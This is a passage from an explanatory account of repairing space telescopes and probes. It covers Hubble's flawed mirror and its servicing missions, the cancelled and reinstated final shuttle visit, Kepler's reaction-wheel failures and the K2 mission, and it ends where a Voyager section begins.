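Perkin-Elmer had other optical devices that revealed the error during manufacture. The table gives their accuracy in waves, where one wave is 633 nanometres, the wavelength of the red laser light used in the tests. The mirror's error was about 0.4 waves.

| Test | Accuracy | Result | How Perkin-Elmer treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | 0.01 waves, by design | A nearly perfect mirror | Accepted it |
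| Inverse null corrector, which imitated a perfect mirror | 0.14 waves | Spherical aberration every time | Blamed the inverse corrector's own lenses |
| Refractive null corrector, made only of lenses | 0.02 waves | Spherical aberration of 0.4 waves | Considered the device less precise and therefore unreliable |

The engineers were right that the second and third devices were less precise than a correctly assembled reflective corrector. Both were too crude to confirm the mirror's final polish but good enough to expose a large mistake. The company called the reflective corrector "certified" and the others "uncertified", without defining the terms or documenting any certification.

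Some staff in the Perkin-Elmer division that made the mirror were deeply worried by the conflicting results, but nobody raised the matter outside it. The company's best optical scientists, who had designed the test equipment, did not follow its use. Costs had risen several-fold, the project was threatened with cancellation, and managers had dropped the final review of the mirror data to save money. NASA had paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror, using null correctors of a different design, and the board believed that this mirror was the right shape. NASA could have used it or Kodak's equipment to check Perkin-Elmer's work, but did not.

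An end-to-end optical test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the telescope's optics. It would have required a large flat mirror and a curved mirror about 15% bigger to test the flat one. Managers believed the test was worth doing only if it was as accurate as the tests of the individual mirrors. The board replied that a much simpler test could have caught an error this large. An advisory group had recommended simple checks late in the project.

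Engineers shone a beam of light 0.36 metres wide through the finished telescope, covering only about 2% of the mirror's area, and checked only where the telescope focused. Careful analysis might have revealed the error, though gravity was distorting the optics because the telescope was lying on its side.

### A telescope built for visits

Tatarewicz explains in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission* that NASA began planning the telescope and the shuttle together around 1971. Maintenance by astronauts would make the telescope last long enough to justify its cost and give the shuttle useful work to do. Planners expected a visit about every two and a half years, which would let them relax some design work and testing before launch. Budget cuts removed some of the replaceable parts from the design, but a reorganisation after a cost crisis in 1983 restored several of them.

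Hubble's instruments and many of its other components were modules with standard fittings that an astronaut in a pressurised suit could reach. Handrails and foot restraints gave the crew something to hold and push against, because an astronaut floating freely would rotate when trying to turn a bolt. Four of the original instruments were boxes of the same size, 0.9 by 0.9 by 2.2 metres, so an optical repair kit could go into the space left by one of them.

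### Measuring the error from star images

Nobody could repolish the mirror in space, but its error was smooth and symmetrical, so another mirror with an equal and opposite error could cancel it. In July 1990 a second panel of optical experts concluded that replacement instruments could restore the planned performance if their designers knew the error accurately enough.

A star is so far away that it is effectively a point, so any spread in its image comes from the telescope. Engineers calculated how a star would look with a given amount of aberration, compared the result with a real picture and adjusted the amount until the two matched. In June they had taken pictures with the secondary mirror in different positions, which changed the focus and altered the rings around the star, giving the calculation more to match. The panel advised taking many more images in a narrow band of near-infrared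 light, where fine detail would be easier to analyse.

The board obtained a separate estimate of the mirror's shape from the null correctors in Connecticut, and forbade anyone to move or adjust the faulty one until investigators had finished measuring it. The old fringe patterns, corrected for the lens error, gave nearly the same shape as the patterns from the rejected refractive corrector. By the spring of 1991, according to the Subaru Telescope lecture, seven teams using independent methods had met at JPL to agree on the figures for the new optics, the kind of cross-checking that Perkin-Elmer had omitted.

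The correction used small mirrors placed where Hubble's optics formed an image of the primary mirror, so each point on a small mirror received light from one point on the primary. Because the primary's edge was 2.1 micrometres too low, light reflected there travelled about 4.2 micrometres too far, down and back. Raising the matching part of the small mirror by 2.1 micrometres removed this extra distance.

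NASA was already planning to replace the main camera, so JPL built the correction into the new one, the Wide Field and Planetary Camera 2. For three of the older instruments, Ball Aerospace built COSTAR (Corrective Optics Space Telescope Axial Replacement), a box the size of a telephone booth with arms that swung small mirrors into the light on its way to them. Ball had to design and build it and have it ready to fly within two years (Launius and DeVorkin, 2014, *Hubble's Legacy*). Astronomers gave up the High Speed Photometer, an instrument for measuring rapid changes in brightness, to make room for COSTAR.

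### Five spacewalks in December 1993

In late 1991, Boggess explained in *The Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission* that NASA was keeping the flight plan open for as long as possible so that the crew could deal with new faults. Several appeared, including two in the solar arrays. The arrays bent each time the telescope passed between sunlight and shadow, which disturbed its aim, and in early 1992 a tensioning system on one of them failed. Joseph Rothenberg, one of the managers, told Tatarewicz that people would have called the mission a success after a single sharp picture, but NASA had promised "a functional telescope, not a stunt".

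The shuttle Endeavour took off on 2 December 1993 with seven astronauts. After catching the telescope with the shuttle's robotic arm and fixing it upright in the cargo bay, they made five spacewalks on consecutive days, working in alternating pairs:

1. Story Musgrave and Jeffrey Hoffman replaced gyroscopes, which sense how the telescope is turning.
2. Kathryn Thornton and Thomas Akers replaced the solar arrays. The bent one could not safely come home, so they let it drift away, and it later burned up in the atmosphere.
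3. Musgrave and Hoffman slid out the old main camera and installed the new one.
4. Thornton and Akers removed the photometer and put COSTAR in its place.
5. Musgrave and Hoffman finished the remaining tasks, including fitting covers over the telescope's magnetometers.

The crew spent more than 35 hours on spacewalks. NASA finished testing the repairs in January 1994, and Tatarewicz writes that Hubble performed far better than expected. He is more cautious about whether it fully matched the original plan, which depends partly on the criteria. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Options for Extending the Life of the Hubble Space Telescope* (2005) describes Hubble's images as 5 to 20 times sharper than those of standard telescopes on the ground. Before launch, NASA had promised images ten times sharper than the best from the ground.

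### The visits of 1997, 1999 and 2002

In February 1997 astronauts replaced Hubble's two original spectrographs, which split light into its colours, with a more capable spectrograph and a near-infrared instrument. NASA planned the next visit for June 2000, but Hubble needed three of its six gyroscopes to do science and they kept failing, so NASA split the visit in two. In December 1999 a crew replaced all six gyroscopes. In March 2002 another crew installed a new main camera, a new power control unit and new solar arrays. NASA expected the arrays to supply 20% more power, according to its *Hubble Space Telescope Servicing Mission 3B Media Reference Guide* (2002).

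The new instruments had built-in correction, so COSTAR was no longer needed once the 2002 camera replaced the last instrument that relied on it. By then, according to the National Research Council, astronauts had made four visits and replaced nearly all of Hubble's key components except its mirrors and supporting structure. Hubble was producing 33 times as much calibrated data as it had after launch.

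### Was it cheaper to repair Hubble or replace it?

Astronomy's *Dec. 5, 1993* (2025) puts the telescope's cost at $1.5 billion, and The Space Review used a round figure of $500 million for a shuttle visit. On these figures the first repair was a bargain, since it rescued the whole investment for a third of its cost, less than four years after launch. The four later visits are harder to judge. At $500 million each they come to $2 billion, and The Space Review reported that Aerospace Corporation analysts estimated the cost of a new 2.4-metre telescope at $1.9 to $2.3 billion. One of their options would have used Kodak's backup mirror. But a replacement would have taken more than eight years to develop, and the estimate was for a telescope carrying one or both of two new instruments that NASA had already built for Hubble.

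The cost of a visit also depends on the accounting. The shuttle programme had to pay for its workforce and launch facilities whether or not it flew to Hubble, so an economist would count only the extra cost of one more flight when deciding whether to make it. The fixed costs also matter when deciding whether to have a shuttle at all. NASA had previously charged its science budget several hundred million dollars per visit, but was discussing $1 billion for the next one. According to the American Institute of Physics, the astronomers Steven Beckwith and Joseph Taylor agreed that a visit was well worth $300 to $400 million, but thought astronomers should review the question at $1 to $2 billion.

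Other astronomers objected that the money would not be available for other projects. The Space Review calculated that $500 million would pay for two medium-sized science satellites, with enough left for a large observatory on the ground. The astronomer George Rieke warned that extending Hubble's life might prevent NASA from building either of two proposed successors, according to The Space Review. In the same article, former astronaut Bruce McCandless pointed out that astronomers were requesting about six times as much observing time as Hubble could provide.

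However, cancelling visits to Hubble would not necessarily have paid for a replacement. Astronomy (2004) found no sign that astronomers were planning another optical or ultraviolet space telescope. Their 2001 ten-year plan had recommended no new medium-sized or large mission of that kind and assumed one more visit to Hubble. Smithsonian Magazine's *Idolizing Hubble* later attributed the shortage of money for other telescopes partly to Hubble's upgrades, but mostly to other pressures on NASA's budget.

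## Why was Hubble's last servicing mission cancelled and then flown?

After the 2002 visit, NASA planned a fifth and final trip to Hubble, which it called Servicing Mission 4 because it had flown the third mission in two parts. The crew would install two new instruments and replace old batteries, gyroscopes and a fine-guidance sensor, which holds the telescope steady on its target. NASA cancelled the mission in January 2004, reinstated it in October 2006 and flew it in May 2009. Hubble's handrails, bolts and sliding instruments still made it easy to service after the cancellation, but for almost three years NASA had no plan to send a crew.

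### The loss of Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the heat shield on the left wing. Ed Weiler, who ran NASA's science programmes, feared for the Hubble mission as soon as he saw the breakup on television, according to The Space Review's *Hubble slips away*.

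The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its report that August. It made 29 recommendations and required NASA to complete 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Crews would have to inspect the heat shield in orbit and be able to repair it. On flights to the International Space Station, they could use the station's cameras, crew and robotic arm. For other flights, the board asked NASA to develop a way to inspect and repair the shield without the station. Its "ultimate objective" was for every flight to be able to do this. The Space Review's *Space shuttle safety and the Hubble servicing mission* noted that this wording let NASA decide when to meet that objective. The Hubble mission was the only planned flight that would not go to the station.

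### No shelter within reach

A damaged shuttle at Hubble could not fly to the station. Hubble's orbit is tilted 28.5 degrees to the equator and the station's 51.6 degrees. Turning an orbit through an angle Δi without changing its speed v takes a change in velocity of

Δv = 2v × sin(Δi / 2) = 2 × 7.6 × sin(11.55°) = about 3 kilometres per second

The shuttle's manoeuvring engines carried enough propellant for about 0.3 kilometres per second.

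NASA argued in *Cancellation of the Fifth Hubble Servicing Mission* (2004) that a stranded shuttle crew could wait at the International Space Station for up to 90 days. At Hubble, the crew would depend on the shuttle's own oxygen. The National Research Council, which reviewed the decision for NASA, calculated that they could last 17 to 30 days there, depending on how soon they switched off nearly all the shuttle's equipment.

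NASA would therefore need a second shuttle on the neighbouring launch pad. After the second shuttle arrived, the damaged one would hold it with a robotic arm while the crew crossed over in three spacewalks. Somebody would have to stay behind to release the arm, so the last crossing would take place with the two craft flying side by side, unattached. NASA had never tried such a transfer. It also worried about launching the rescuers before engineers had understood and corrected whatever had damaged the first shuttle.

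### O'Keefe's decision

NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, told the Hubble team on 16 January 2004 that he had cancelled the mission. He called the decision "razor thin" and gave safety as the reason. Two days earlier, President George W. Bush had announced a plan to send astronauts back to the Moon, and the timing made it look as though NASA had cancelled the mission to help pay for that plan.

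NASA's chief historian, Steven Dick, later interviewed the people involved, and The Space Review reported their accounts. O'Keefe said his doubts had grown each month from September 2003, as progress reports showed how hard it would be to meet the board's recommendations. Bill Readdy, who ran the shuttle programme's parent office, was struck by the board's finding that NASA was not a "learning organization" and worried that pressing ahead with Hubble would suggest the agency had learned nothing from Columbia. Senior managers left the mission out of the budget over the Thanksgiving weekend. NASA's comptroller, Steve Isakowitz, said that cost played no part and that the budget only determined when they had to decide.

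All of these witnesses were defending their own decision, although NASA's records do show that Isakowitz presented a budget without the mission on 2 December, six weeks before Bush's speech. But money and safety were partly linked. O'Keefe told the National Research Council that his reasons included the time and resources needed to develop inspection and repair methods for a single flight. NASA put the total cost at $1.7 to $2.4 billion, including $550 to $640 million for independent inspection, repair and rescue. The council expected the real cost to be much lower, because NASA could reuse methods it was already developing for the station.

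The schedule was also partly NASA's choice. In March 2004 NASA said it could launch to Hubble no earlier than spring 2007, and that the telescope might stop working before a crew arrived. NASA was assuming that station flights would go first. The council found that Hubble could have the seventh flight after the shuttle returned to service, a flight then due in July 2006. This would delay the station by four to six months.

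### The National Research Council's assessment

Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, where NASA manages Hubble, asked for an independent opinion on whether the board's recommendations required the cancellation. Gehman replied in March 2004 that his board was "split on the merits of flying this mission", according to the National Research Council, and called for a thorough study of the risks and benefits. The council appointed a 21-member committee, which finished its report that December.

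The committee expected three kinds of part to wear out. The table sets its forecasts, and NASA's for the batteries, beside what happened.

| Part | Needed for normal science | Forecast in 2004 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscopes | 3 | Two working by late 2006 and one by mid to late 2007 | Hubble worked with two from 2005 to 2008 |
| Batteries | 5 of 6 | Too weak in 2007 or 2008 | The original 1990 batteries lasted until 2009 |
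| Fine-guidance sensors | 2 of 3 | One failure between October 2007 and October 2009, another between January 2010 and January 2012 | Astronauts replaced one in 2009 |

The batteries mattered most for the telescope's survival. If they ran too low, the structure holding the optics would cool enough to suffer permanent damage. Without enough gyroscopes, Hubble could still hold a safe position, but the committee expected scientific observations to stop.

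NASA was by then pursuing a robotic repair. In June 2004 it asked companies to propose a craft that could service the telescope and later bring it down (*Hubble Space Telescope (HST) Robotic Servicing/Deorbit Module*, 2004). It planned to develop the craft in 39 months, but the National Research Council called the chance of doing so "remote" and considered February 2010 the most likely launch date, about 29 months after the failing gyroscopes would have ended observations. No robotic craft had approached and caught a satellite in the way the plan required, and the Hubble team had little experience with robotics. The robot could do little about faults that appeared after engineers had designed it. The council estimated an 80% risk that a robotic mission would fail to give Hubble three more years of science, compared with 30% for a mission flown by astronauts.

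The committee largely rejected NASA's safety argument. Most of the danger of a shuttle flight came during launch and landing, which were much the same whether the shuttle was going to Hubble or the station. NASA would have to solve the foam problem before flying anywhere, so crews would rarely need shelter. The station was also a less dependable refuge than it seemed, because its life-support equipment had no backup when supporting ten people, so a single failure could end their stay. The committee concluded that the extra risk of going to Hubble instead of the station was "extremely small". AIP's *NRC Panel Endorses Shuttle Servicing Mission to Hubble* (2004) quotes its judgement that the ratio of benefit to risk was high for a servicing mission by astronauts and low for a robotic one.

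The committee's comparison of the two risks was qualitative, since NASA had not finished its own calculation. It also compared one Hubble flight with one station flight, whereas O'Keefe was deciding whether to add a flight. By then NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights (nearly 2%), and an additional crew would face that full risk. NASA had concluded from the accident that the best way to reduce risk was to fly less. The committee thought Hubble was worth one more flight, and engineering data alone could not settle that disagreement.

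The shuttle was ready much later than either side expected, and Hubble lasted longer. Engineers had prepared a way to run the telescope on two gyroscopes, and they switched to it early to save the third. Discover's *How NASA Is Adapting To An Aging Hubble Telescope* reports that the telescope's ability to detect objects hardly changed in this mode. The workaround kept Hubble observing through the period when the committee had expected a gap. The astronauts arrived only nine months before the committee's date for the robot, though the robot would probably have been late too.

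### Griffin's approval

NASA dropped the robotic repair early in 2005, and O'Keefe left the agency. His successor, the engineer Michael Griffin, promised to reconsider a shuttle mission once the fleet was flying safely. On the first flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off the tank. It missed the shuttle, but NASA spent another year correcting the tank. Two successful flights followed in 2006. On one of them, spacewalkers tested whether the end of the shuttle's new inspection boom was steady enough to stand on during heat-shield repairs. The committee had suggested using the boom as a work platform at Hubble, where there was no station to hold on to.

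On 31 October 2006 Griffin approved the mission for 2008. He kept the requirement for a second shuttle on standby, which O'Keefe's managers had considered too burdensome. NASA now knew more about inspection and repair, but the limited oxygen and the difficult transfer between shuttles had not changed since 2004. The main change was that NASA's new leadership was willing to organise a rescue flight for a telescope mission.

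### A failure two weeks before launch

The crew was due to leave in mid-October 2008. On 27 September, a failure disabled half of the unit that collects data from Hubble's instruments and prepares them for transmission. Engineers switched to the other half by radio, and observations resumed in October. But this half had no backup, so its failure would have stopped all the telescope's science.

NASA postponed the flight for seven months while engineers tested a spare unit that had been kept on the ground and prepared it for space. If the original unit had failed a month later, the last crew would already have left Hubble. A robot built for a fixed list of tasks would have been poorly suited to handling the unexpected failure.

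### What the crew replaced and repaired

Atlantis took off on 11 May 2009, while Endeavour stood ready on the other pad for a rescue flight with a crew of four. Atlantis's crew inspected the heat shield with the boom and found only minor damage, so NASA never needed to launch Endeavour for a rescue.

The astronauts made five spacewalks in five days, totaling almost 37 hours. They replaced the failed data unit, all six gyroscopes, all six batteries and one guidance sensor, and added new insulation. One of the new gyroscope boxes did not fit, so they installed a refurbished spare. They also replaced the camera installed in 1993 with Wide Field Camera 3, and COSTAR, the old box of corrective mirrors, with the Cosmic Origins Spectrograph.

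The hardest work was repairing two instruments not designed for repair in orbit. A power supply had failed in the Space Telescope Imaging Spectrograph in 2004, and a short circuit had disabled most of the Advanced Camera for Surveys in 2007. The crew could not replace the instruments because NASA had no spares, so they had to open the covers and change individual circuit boards while wearing thick gloves.

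The spectrograph's cover had more than 100 small screws, any of which could have drifted into the telescope. Engineers had made a clear plate to fit over the cover, with a hole above each screw that let a tool through but kept the loose screw trapped. Before fitting the plate, Michael Massimino had to remove a handrail, and the head of its last bolt wore smooth. Engineers in Maryland tested a copy to see how hard he would have to pull, and he then broke the handrail off by hand. The spectrograph worked again. The crew also restored the camera's wide-field channel, which astronomers used most, but its high-resolution channel never recovered.

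They also attached a ring to the base of the telescope so a later craft could dock with it. The committee had recommended this to prepare for Hubble's eventual removal from orbit. The last shuttle flew in 2011.

### One gyroscope and a falling orbit

By June 2024 only three of Hubble's six gyroscopes were left, and one of them kept giving faulty readings, so NASA began to run the telescope on one and keep another in reserve. Other sensors, including magnetometers and star trackers, now supply the missing information until the guidance sensors lock on to a target. Hubble takes longer to turn and can observe only about half the sky at any moment, though all of it comes into view over a year. It also cannot track anything closer than Mars. According to Foust's *Hubble limps along*, this affects about 1% of the telescope's recent investigations.

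Scientific American reported a 2016 estimate that operating with one gyroscope could reduce Hubble's scientific productivity by up to 25%. Foust points out that the study did not explain how it defined productivity, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the committee had assumed in 2004 that Hubble could do no science with one gyroscope. In Spaceflight Now's *Despite Gyro Failure, NASA Says Hubble Space Telescope Still Up to World-Class Science* (2024), project manager Patrick Crouse estimated a more than 70% chance of having at least one working gyroscope through 2035.

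Hubble's orbit may not last that long. The telescope has no engine, and the thin upper atmosphere continually slows it. It falls faster when the Sun is active, because solar activity heats and expands that part of the atmosphere. An analysis in July 2026 gave a 10% chance of re-entry by September 2032 and a 50% chance by December 2033, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA asks companies to boost Hubble to 600 km by 2032* (2026). Hubble is heavy enough that pieces could reach the ground, with a remote chance of hurting someone.

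In 2022 the entrepreneur Jared Isaacman, who had paid for and commanded a private flight to orbit, proposed using a SpaceX capsule to raise Hubble's orbit. NASA studied the idea and asked other companies for theirs, with replies due in January 2023, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Issues Hubble Spacecraft Reboost Capabilities RFI*. In June 2024 NASA's astrophysics director, Mark Clampin, said the agency would not pursue it "right now", Michigan Public (2024) reported. He was concerned that an accident could end Hubble's work while it was still productive, whereas in 2004 NASA had weighed the danger to a crew against the telescope's survival.

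Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025. In June 2026, Clampin's successor, Shawn Domagal-Goldman, said that NASA was considering a mission to raise Hubble's orbit if it could reduce the telescope's running costs (Rabie, 2026). On 29 October 2026, NASA issued a new request for information from companies about raising the telescope to at least 600 kilometres, servicing it, or bringing it down under control (NASA, 2026). Any boost or servicing mission must leave the telescope unharmed, and NASA expects such a mission to fly by 2032.

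NASA has not committed to buying anything, and its attempt to raise another telescope, Swift, failed earlier in 2026. But the case for trying with Hubble is stronger than it was in 2024, because its expected re-entry is closer and astronomers request about seven times as much observing time as it can provide. NASA does not expect a replacement before about 2040. Companies had until 30 November to reply, and on 24 November BGR's *Astronomers Could Lose Hubble Within A Decade* still described all three options as open.

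## How did Kepler get a second mission after losing its pointing?

Kepler was a NASA space telescope that spent four years watching one patch of sky for planets passing in front of their stars. It had to hold extremely still, and in May 2013 it lost the second of the four reaction wheels that steadied it. Engineers could not repair the wheels, just as they could not repair the main antenna on Galileo, which explored Jupiter without it. They also could not resume Kepler's original search, so they designed a different mission, K2, that used the parts that still worked.

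### Why a planet hunter must hold still

A planet that crosses in front of its star, an event called a transit, blocks a share of the starlight equal to the square of the planet's radius divided by the star's. For a planet the size of Earth and a star the size of the Sun, the dip is

(6,371 / 696,000)² = 0.000084, or 84 parts per million (ppm)

Howell, Sobeck and colleagues (2014), in *The K2 Mission*, put Kepler's error at 18 ppm over six hours for a star of 12th magnitude, which is about 250 times too faint to see with the naked eye. The Kepler team needed a signal about seven times larger than the error to claim a detection. Averaging n transits divides the error by the square root of n, so for a six-hour transit the team needed

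n = (7 × 18 / 84)² = 2.25

or, in practice, three transits. A planet in an orbit like Earth's transits only once a year, so Kepler had to watch the same stars for more than three years.

Any movement of the telescope could make a star appear to dim as if a planet were passing in front of it. Each camera pixel covers 4 arcseconds of sky, and some pixels are more sensitive than others. If 1% of a star's light moves onto a pixel that is 1% less sensitive, the star appears to fade by 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 ppm, which is more than the dip from an Earth-sized planet. Kepler therefore had to hold its aim to within 9 milliarcseconds, about 1/440 of a pixel.

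### Reaction wheels and their reputation

A reaction wheel is a flywheel on an electric motor. When the motor spins the wheel one way, the spacecraft slowly turns the other way. Two wheels can turn a craft around any axis in the plane of their own axes, but not around the axis perpendicular to that plane. Full control therefore takes three wheels. Kepler carried four, so it could lose one and keep full control.

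Engineers had reason to worry about the wheels before launch. According to Scientific American's *The Wheels Come Off Kepler Planet-Finding Mission*, nearly identical wheels from the same manufacturer had failed or become unreliable on NASA's FUSE telescope in 2001 and on Japan's Hayabusa probe in 2004 and 2005. Another failed in 2007 on TIMED, a NASA satellite that studies the upper atmosphere. By then Kepler was ready for launch. Its managers decided that overhauling the wheel system or adding more spares would cost too much and add years of delay to a mission they had already postponed twice.

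In early 2008 the team removed all four wheels and sent them back to the manufacturer, which replaced the ball bearings because they already showed pitting. John Troeltzsch, who managed the programme at Ball Aerospace, Kepler's builder, said the team believed the changes would prevent further failures of this kind. William Borucki, the mission's lead scientist, added that the risk seemed smaller because Kepler needed to work for only three and a half years.

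By that standard the wheels were just good enough. The first failed after three years and four months, but the other three carried Kepler to the end of its planned mission in November 2012. Most stars had turned out to vary more than the Sun, which made small dips harder to recognise, so NASA had extended the mission to 2016 to collect more transits. A second wheel failure cut that extension short.

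### Failures in July 2012 and May 2013

Wheel 2 failed on 14 July 2012, when friction in it rose to about seven times its normal level and exceeded the force the control software was commanding. Kepler continued on the other three. Dennehy's *Spacecraft Hybrid (Mixed-Actuator) Attitude Control Experiences on NASA Science Missions* describes how engineers tried to protect them by warming them, raising their minimum speed and running them in both directions. When friction rose in wheel 4 early in 2013, controllers stopped observing for ten days, hoping its lubricant would spread out again, but the friction stayed high.

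Wheel 4 failed on 11 May. Controllers discovered this three days later, at the next routine contact, when they found Kepler in safe mode, using its thrusters to keep its solar panels facing the Sun. The wheel did not turn even when they ordered it to full speed.

Safe mode would have used up the propellant within months, so on 15 May the team moved Kepler into a "point rest state", in which the thrusters pushed the craft one way and sunlight slowly pushed it back. The Space Review's *Kepler's uncertain future* reported that Kepler could stay in this state for years, which gave the team time to investigate.

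A month before the failure, NASA held a workshop on controlling spacecraft with only two wheels. JPL engineers reported there that two wheels plus thrusters could not meet Kepler's 9-milliarcsecond requirement on its original field, mainly because the thrusters' smallest pulse was too strong for fine pointing. Ball had not begun to design a two-wheel system because it was concentrating on preserving the remaining wheels. The makers of Dawn, an asteroid probe with the same wheel trouble, had started designing theirs within months of its first wheel failure. If Ball had done the same, Kepler might have returned to work sooner, but JPL's result suggests it would still have lost its original field.

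### Attempts to restart the wheels

Kepler was tens of millions of kilometres from Earth, too far for astronauts to visit. In July 2013 engineers tried to free the wheels by commanding them to turn in both directions. Both moved, but one turned only counterclockwise, according to Nextgov's *Kepler space telescope overcomes latest challenge* (2013).

On 8 August they tested whether wheel 2 could work alongside the two good wheels. SpaceRef's *Kepler Mission Manager Update* (2013) describes three planned stages, each needing steadier pointing than the last:

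1. In the first stage, the wheels had only to keep Kepler out of safe mode. They held its aim to within about 10 arcseconds, compared with about one when all was well.
2. In the second, they had to point the antenna accurately enough to send data to Earth. Friction in wheel 2 rose sharply, and the error grew to more than an arcminute (60 arcseconds). After about four hours the motor could no longer overcome the friction, and Kepler went into safe mode.
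3. The third stage, a test of the pointing needed for science, never took place.

Even the best result was more than 1,000 times worse than the original requirement. NASA announced on 15 August that it had stopped trying to fully restore the telescope.

### An open call for ideas

NASA was already looking for other uses for Kepler. On 2 August, six days before the pointing test, NASA's *Soliciting Community Input* (2013) gave researchers a month to propose observations that a two-wheel Kepler could make. It offered no funding and warned that changes to the flight software would be slow and expensive. It also asked for ways to measure brightness accurately while stars drifted across the camera. Researchers sent in 42 papers, and NASA's engineering safety centre separately asked for ideas for controlling the craft.

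The proposals had to be worth paying for, since running Kepler cost about $20 million a year and NASA would compare any new mission with its other telescopes. Engineers and scientists reviewed the control ideas at a two-day meeting in September. The project then chose a design by Ball, whose engineers knew the spacecraft best and had begun working on the design soon after wheel 4 failed.

### Balancing the craft in sunlight

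Sunlight pushes on everything it hits. At Earth's distance from the Sun, which is close to Kepler's, the pressure on a surface that absorbs the light is its power divided by the speed of light:

1,361 / 299,792,458 = 0.0000045 newtons per square metre

Sunlight pushes on ten square metres with a force of about the weight of five milligrams. The push is constant, and if it is stronger on one side of a spacecraft than on the other, it slowly turns the craft. Reaction wheels can resist this by spinning faster, until the thrusters fire to let them slow down again. With two working wheels, Kepler could resist turning around two axes, but it had no wheel to stop it rolling around the third, the line along which the telescope looked.

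Kepler could be kept from rolling because its sunlit side is symmetrical. If the Sun lies exactly on the line of symmetry, sunlight's push on one half cancels its push on the other. But Kepler orbits the Sun, so while the telescope stares at fixed stars, the Sun's direction changes by about one degree a day. The Sun moves along the line of symmetry, and the balance lasts, only when the telescope points along the plane of its orbit. That plane nearly matches Earth's orbital plane, the ecliptic. Kepler's original field was far north of it.

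The balance was unstable. Once Kepler rolled slightly off it, sunlight pushed it further, so the thrusters had to nudge it back about every six hours. The thrusters also slowed the wheels every two days. Some engineers feared that the balance would be very hard to hold, but Dennehy reports that in early flight tests the push grew more gently than they had expected.

NASA engineers suggested a further refinement, in which the two remaining wheels kept a constant spin around an axis at right angles to the orbital plane. This steadied Kepler as spin steadies a top. Small changes in that spin turned the telescope within the plane to follow its target.

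Howell and colleagues write that controllers could operate K2 by changing tables of parameters, without new flight software. The team refined the method in flight from October 2013 and began a trial campaign in March 2014. Each campaign observed one field for about 80 days, because after that either the solar panels would face too far from the Sun or sunlight would enter the telescope. Kepler stored its data until the end of each campaign, then turned its antenna towards Earth to transmit them.

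### Recovering the lost precision

Howell and colleagues compared a 12th-magnitude star observed in the two-wheel tests with a similar one from the original mission. The error in a single 30-minute exposure rose from 99 ppm to 404 ppm, and the error over six hours rose from 18 ppm to 82 ppm. Kepler was nearly as steady as before within each exposure. Most of the extra error came from the slow roll between thruster firings, which moved stars by up to a pixel.

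Vanderburg and Johnson (2014), in *A Technique for Extracting Highly Precise Photometry for the Two-Wheeled Kepler Mission*, corrected this with software on the ground. Their method depends on the fact that each star drifted back and forth along the same short path on the camera, over and over. For each star, they:

1. measured its brightness and position in every exposure, and discarded exposures taken while the thrusters were firing;
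2. removed slow changes lasting more than about a day and a half, which mostly come from the star itself;
3. divided the path into 15 sections and averaged the star's brightness in each, which showed how brightness depended on position;
4. divided the original measurements by that pattern.

A planet's transits normally fall at different points on the path, so the correction does not remove them. Vanderburg and Johnson tested this by adding artificial transits to the raw images of two stars and processing the images as usual. The planet sizes they recovered matched the simulated sizes within the margin of error. They warned that the method could weaken the signal of a planet whose orbital period was about the same as the interval between thruster firings, because its transits would keep falling at the same point on the path.

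The table gives their median six-hour errors in ppm for stars of different brightness (a higher magnitude means a fainter star). The last column is the share of the lost precision that the software restored.

| Magnitude | K2, uncorrected | K2, corrected | Original Kepler | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 170 | 31 | 18 | 91% |
| 11–12 | 163 | 33 | 22 | 92% |
| 12–13 | 157 | 40 | 30 | 92% |
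| 14–15 | 365 | 164 | 81 | 71% |

These results came from only six and a half days of good data, but the method also worked on longer observations. *Reduced Light Curves from Campaign 0 of the K2 Mission* (2014) applied a similar correction to nearly 8,000 targets. *High Precision Photometry for K2 Campaign 1* (2015) rated Vanderburg and Johnson's results the most precise so far, but noted that they still contained variations linked to the spacecraft's roll. Other teams then developed rival methods, some of which modelled the drift statistically.

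### A different search for planets

Better software could not make up for the shorter campaigns. By the earlier formula, an error of 40 ppm means that an Earth-sized planet must transit 12 times to be detected, instead of three. Only a planet that orbits its star in less than a week transits that often in 80 days. Vanderburg and Johnson estimated that K2 could just detect an Earth-sized planet in a three-day orbit around a bright star like the Sun. A planet in a one-year orbit would transit at most once in a campaign, so K2 could not continue Kepler's main task of measuring how common planets like Earth are.

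Scientists disagreed about whether the first four years of data were enough for that. Borucki expected a reasonable estimate. Sara Seager, a planet researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the statistics would be good only for orbits of up to about 200 days.

K2 observed roughly 10,000 stars per campaign, down from 150,000 in the original mission, but it kept moving to new parts of the sky. Howell and colleagues planned to cover ten times the original area in two years. Astronomers proposed all the targets, which included star clusters, galaxies and exploding stars. Small, cool stars were especially promising, because a planet blocks four times as much of the light from a star half the Sun's width as it would from the Sun. Howell and colleagues predicted that K2 would find about 100 planets a year of up to twice Earth's radius around such stars. Astronomers announced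 the mission's first planet in December 2014 and have since confirmed several hundred in its data.

K2 depended on its thrusters for pointing, so propellant limited its life. Howell and colleagues expected it to last two to three years, but it lasted more than four. *Kepler's Last Planet Discoveries* (2023) reports that the team noticed a sudden fall in fuel pressure more than halfway through Campaign 18. A short Campaign 19 followed, in which astronomers later found two more planets and a possible third. According to Universe Today's *Spacecraft Gyroscopes And Reaction Wheels. You Can Never Have Enough*, the fuel had run out by 30 October 2018, and NASA ended the mission.

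## How are the Voyagers repaired almost fifty years after launch?

NASA launched Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 in 1977 to fly past Jupiter and Saturn. Voyager 2 went on to Uranus and Neptune, and both craft have since left the heliosphere, the bubble of particles and magnetic fields that the Sun creates. JPL's engineers still repair them by radio, as they did Spirit and Galileo. But the engineers now wait two days after sending Voyager 1 a command to receive its reply, parts are wearing out, and no copy of the craft's computers survives on Earth for testing patches. At the start of December 2026, they had not yet solved Voyager 1's latest fault, a loss of data in November.

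### Three computers and their spares

Each Voyager has three computers with separate jobs.

| Computer | Job | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Stores and carries out orders from Earth | 4,096 words of 18 bits |
| Attitude control | Keeps the antenna pointed at Earth | 4,096 words of 18 bits |
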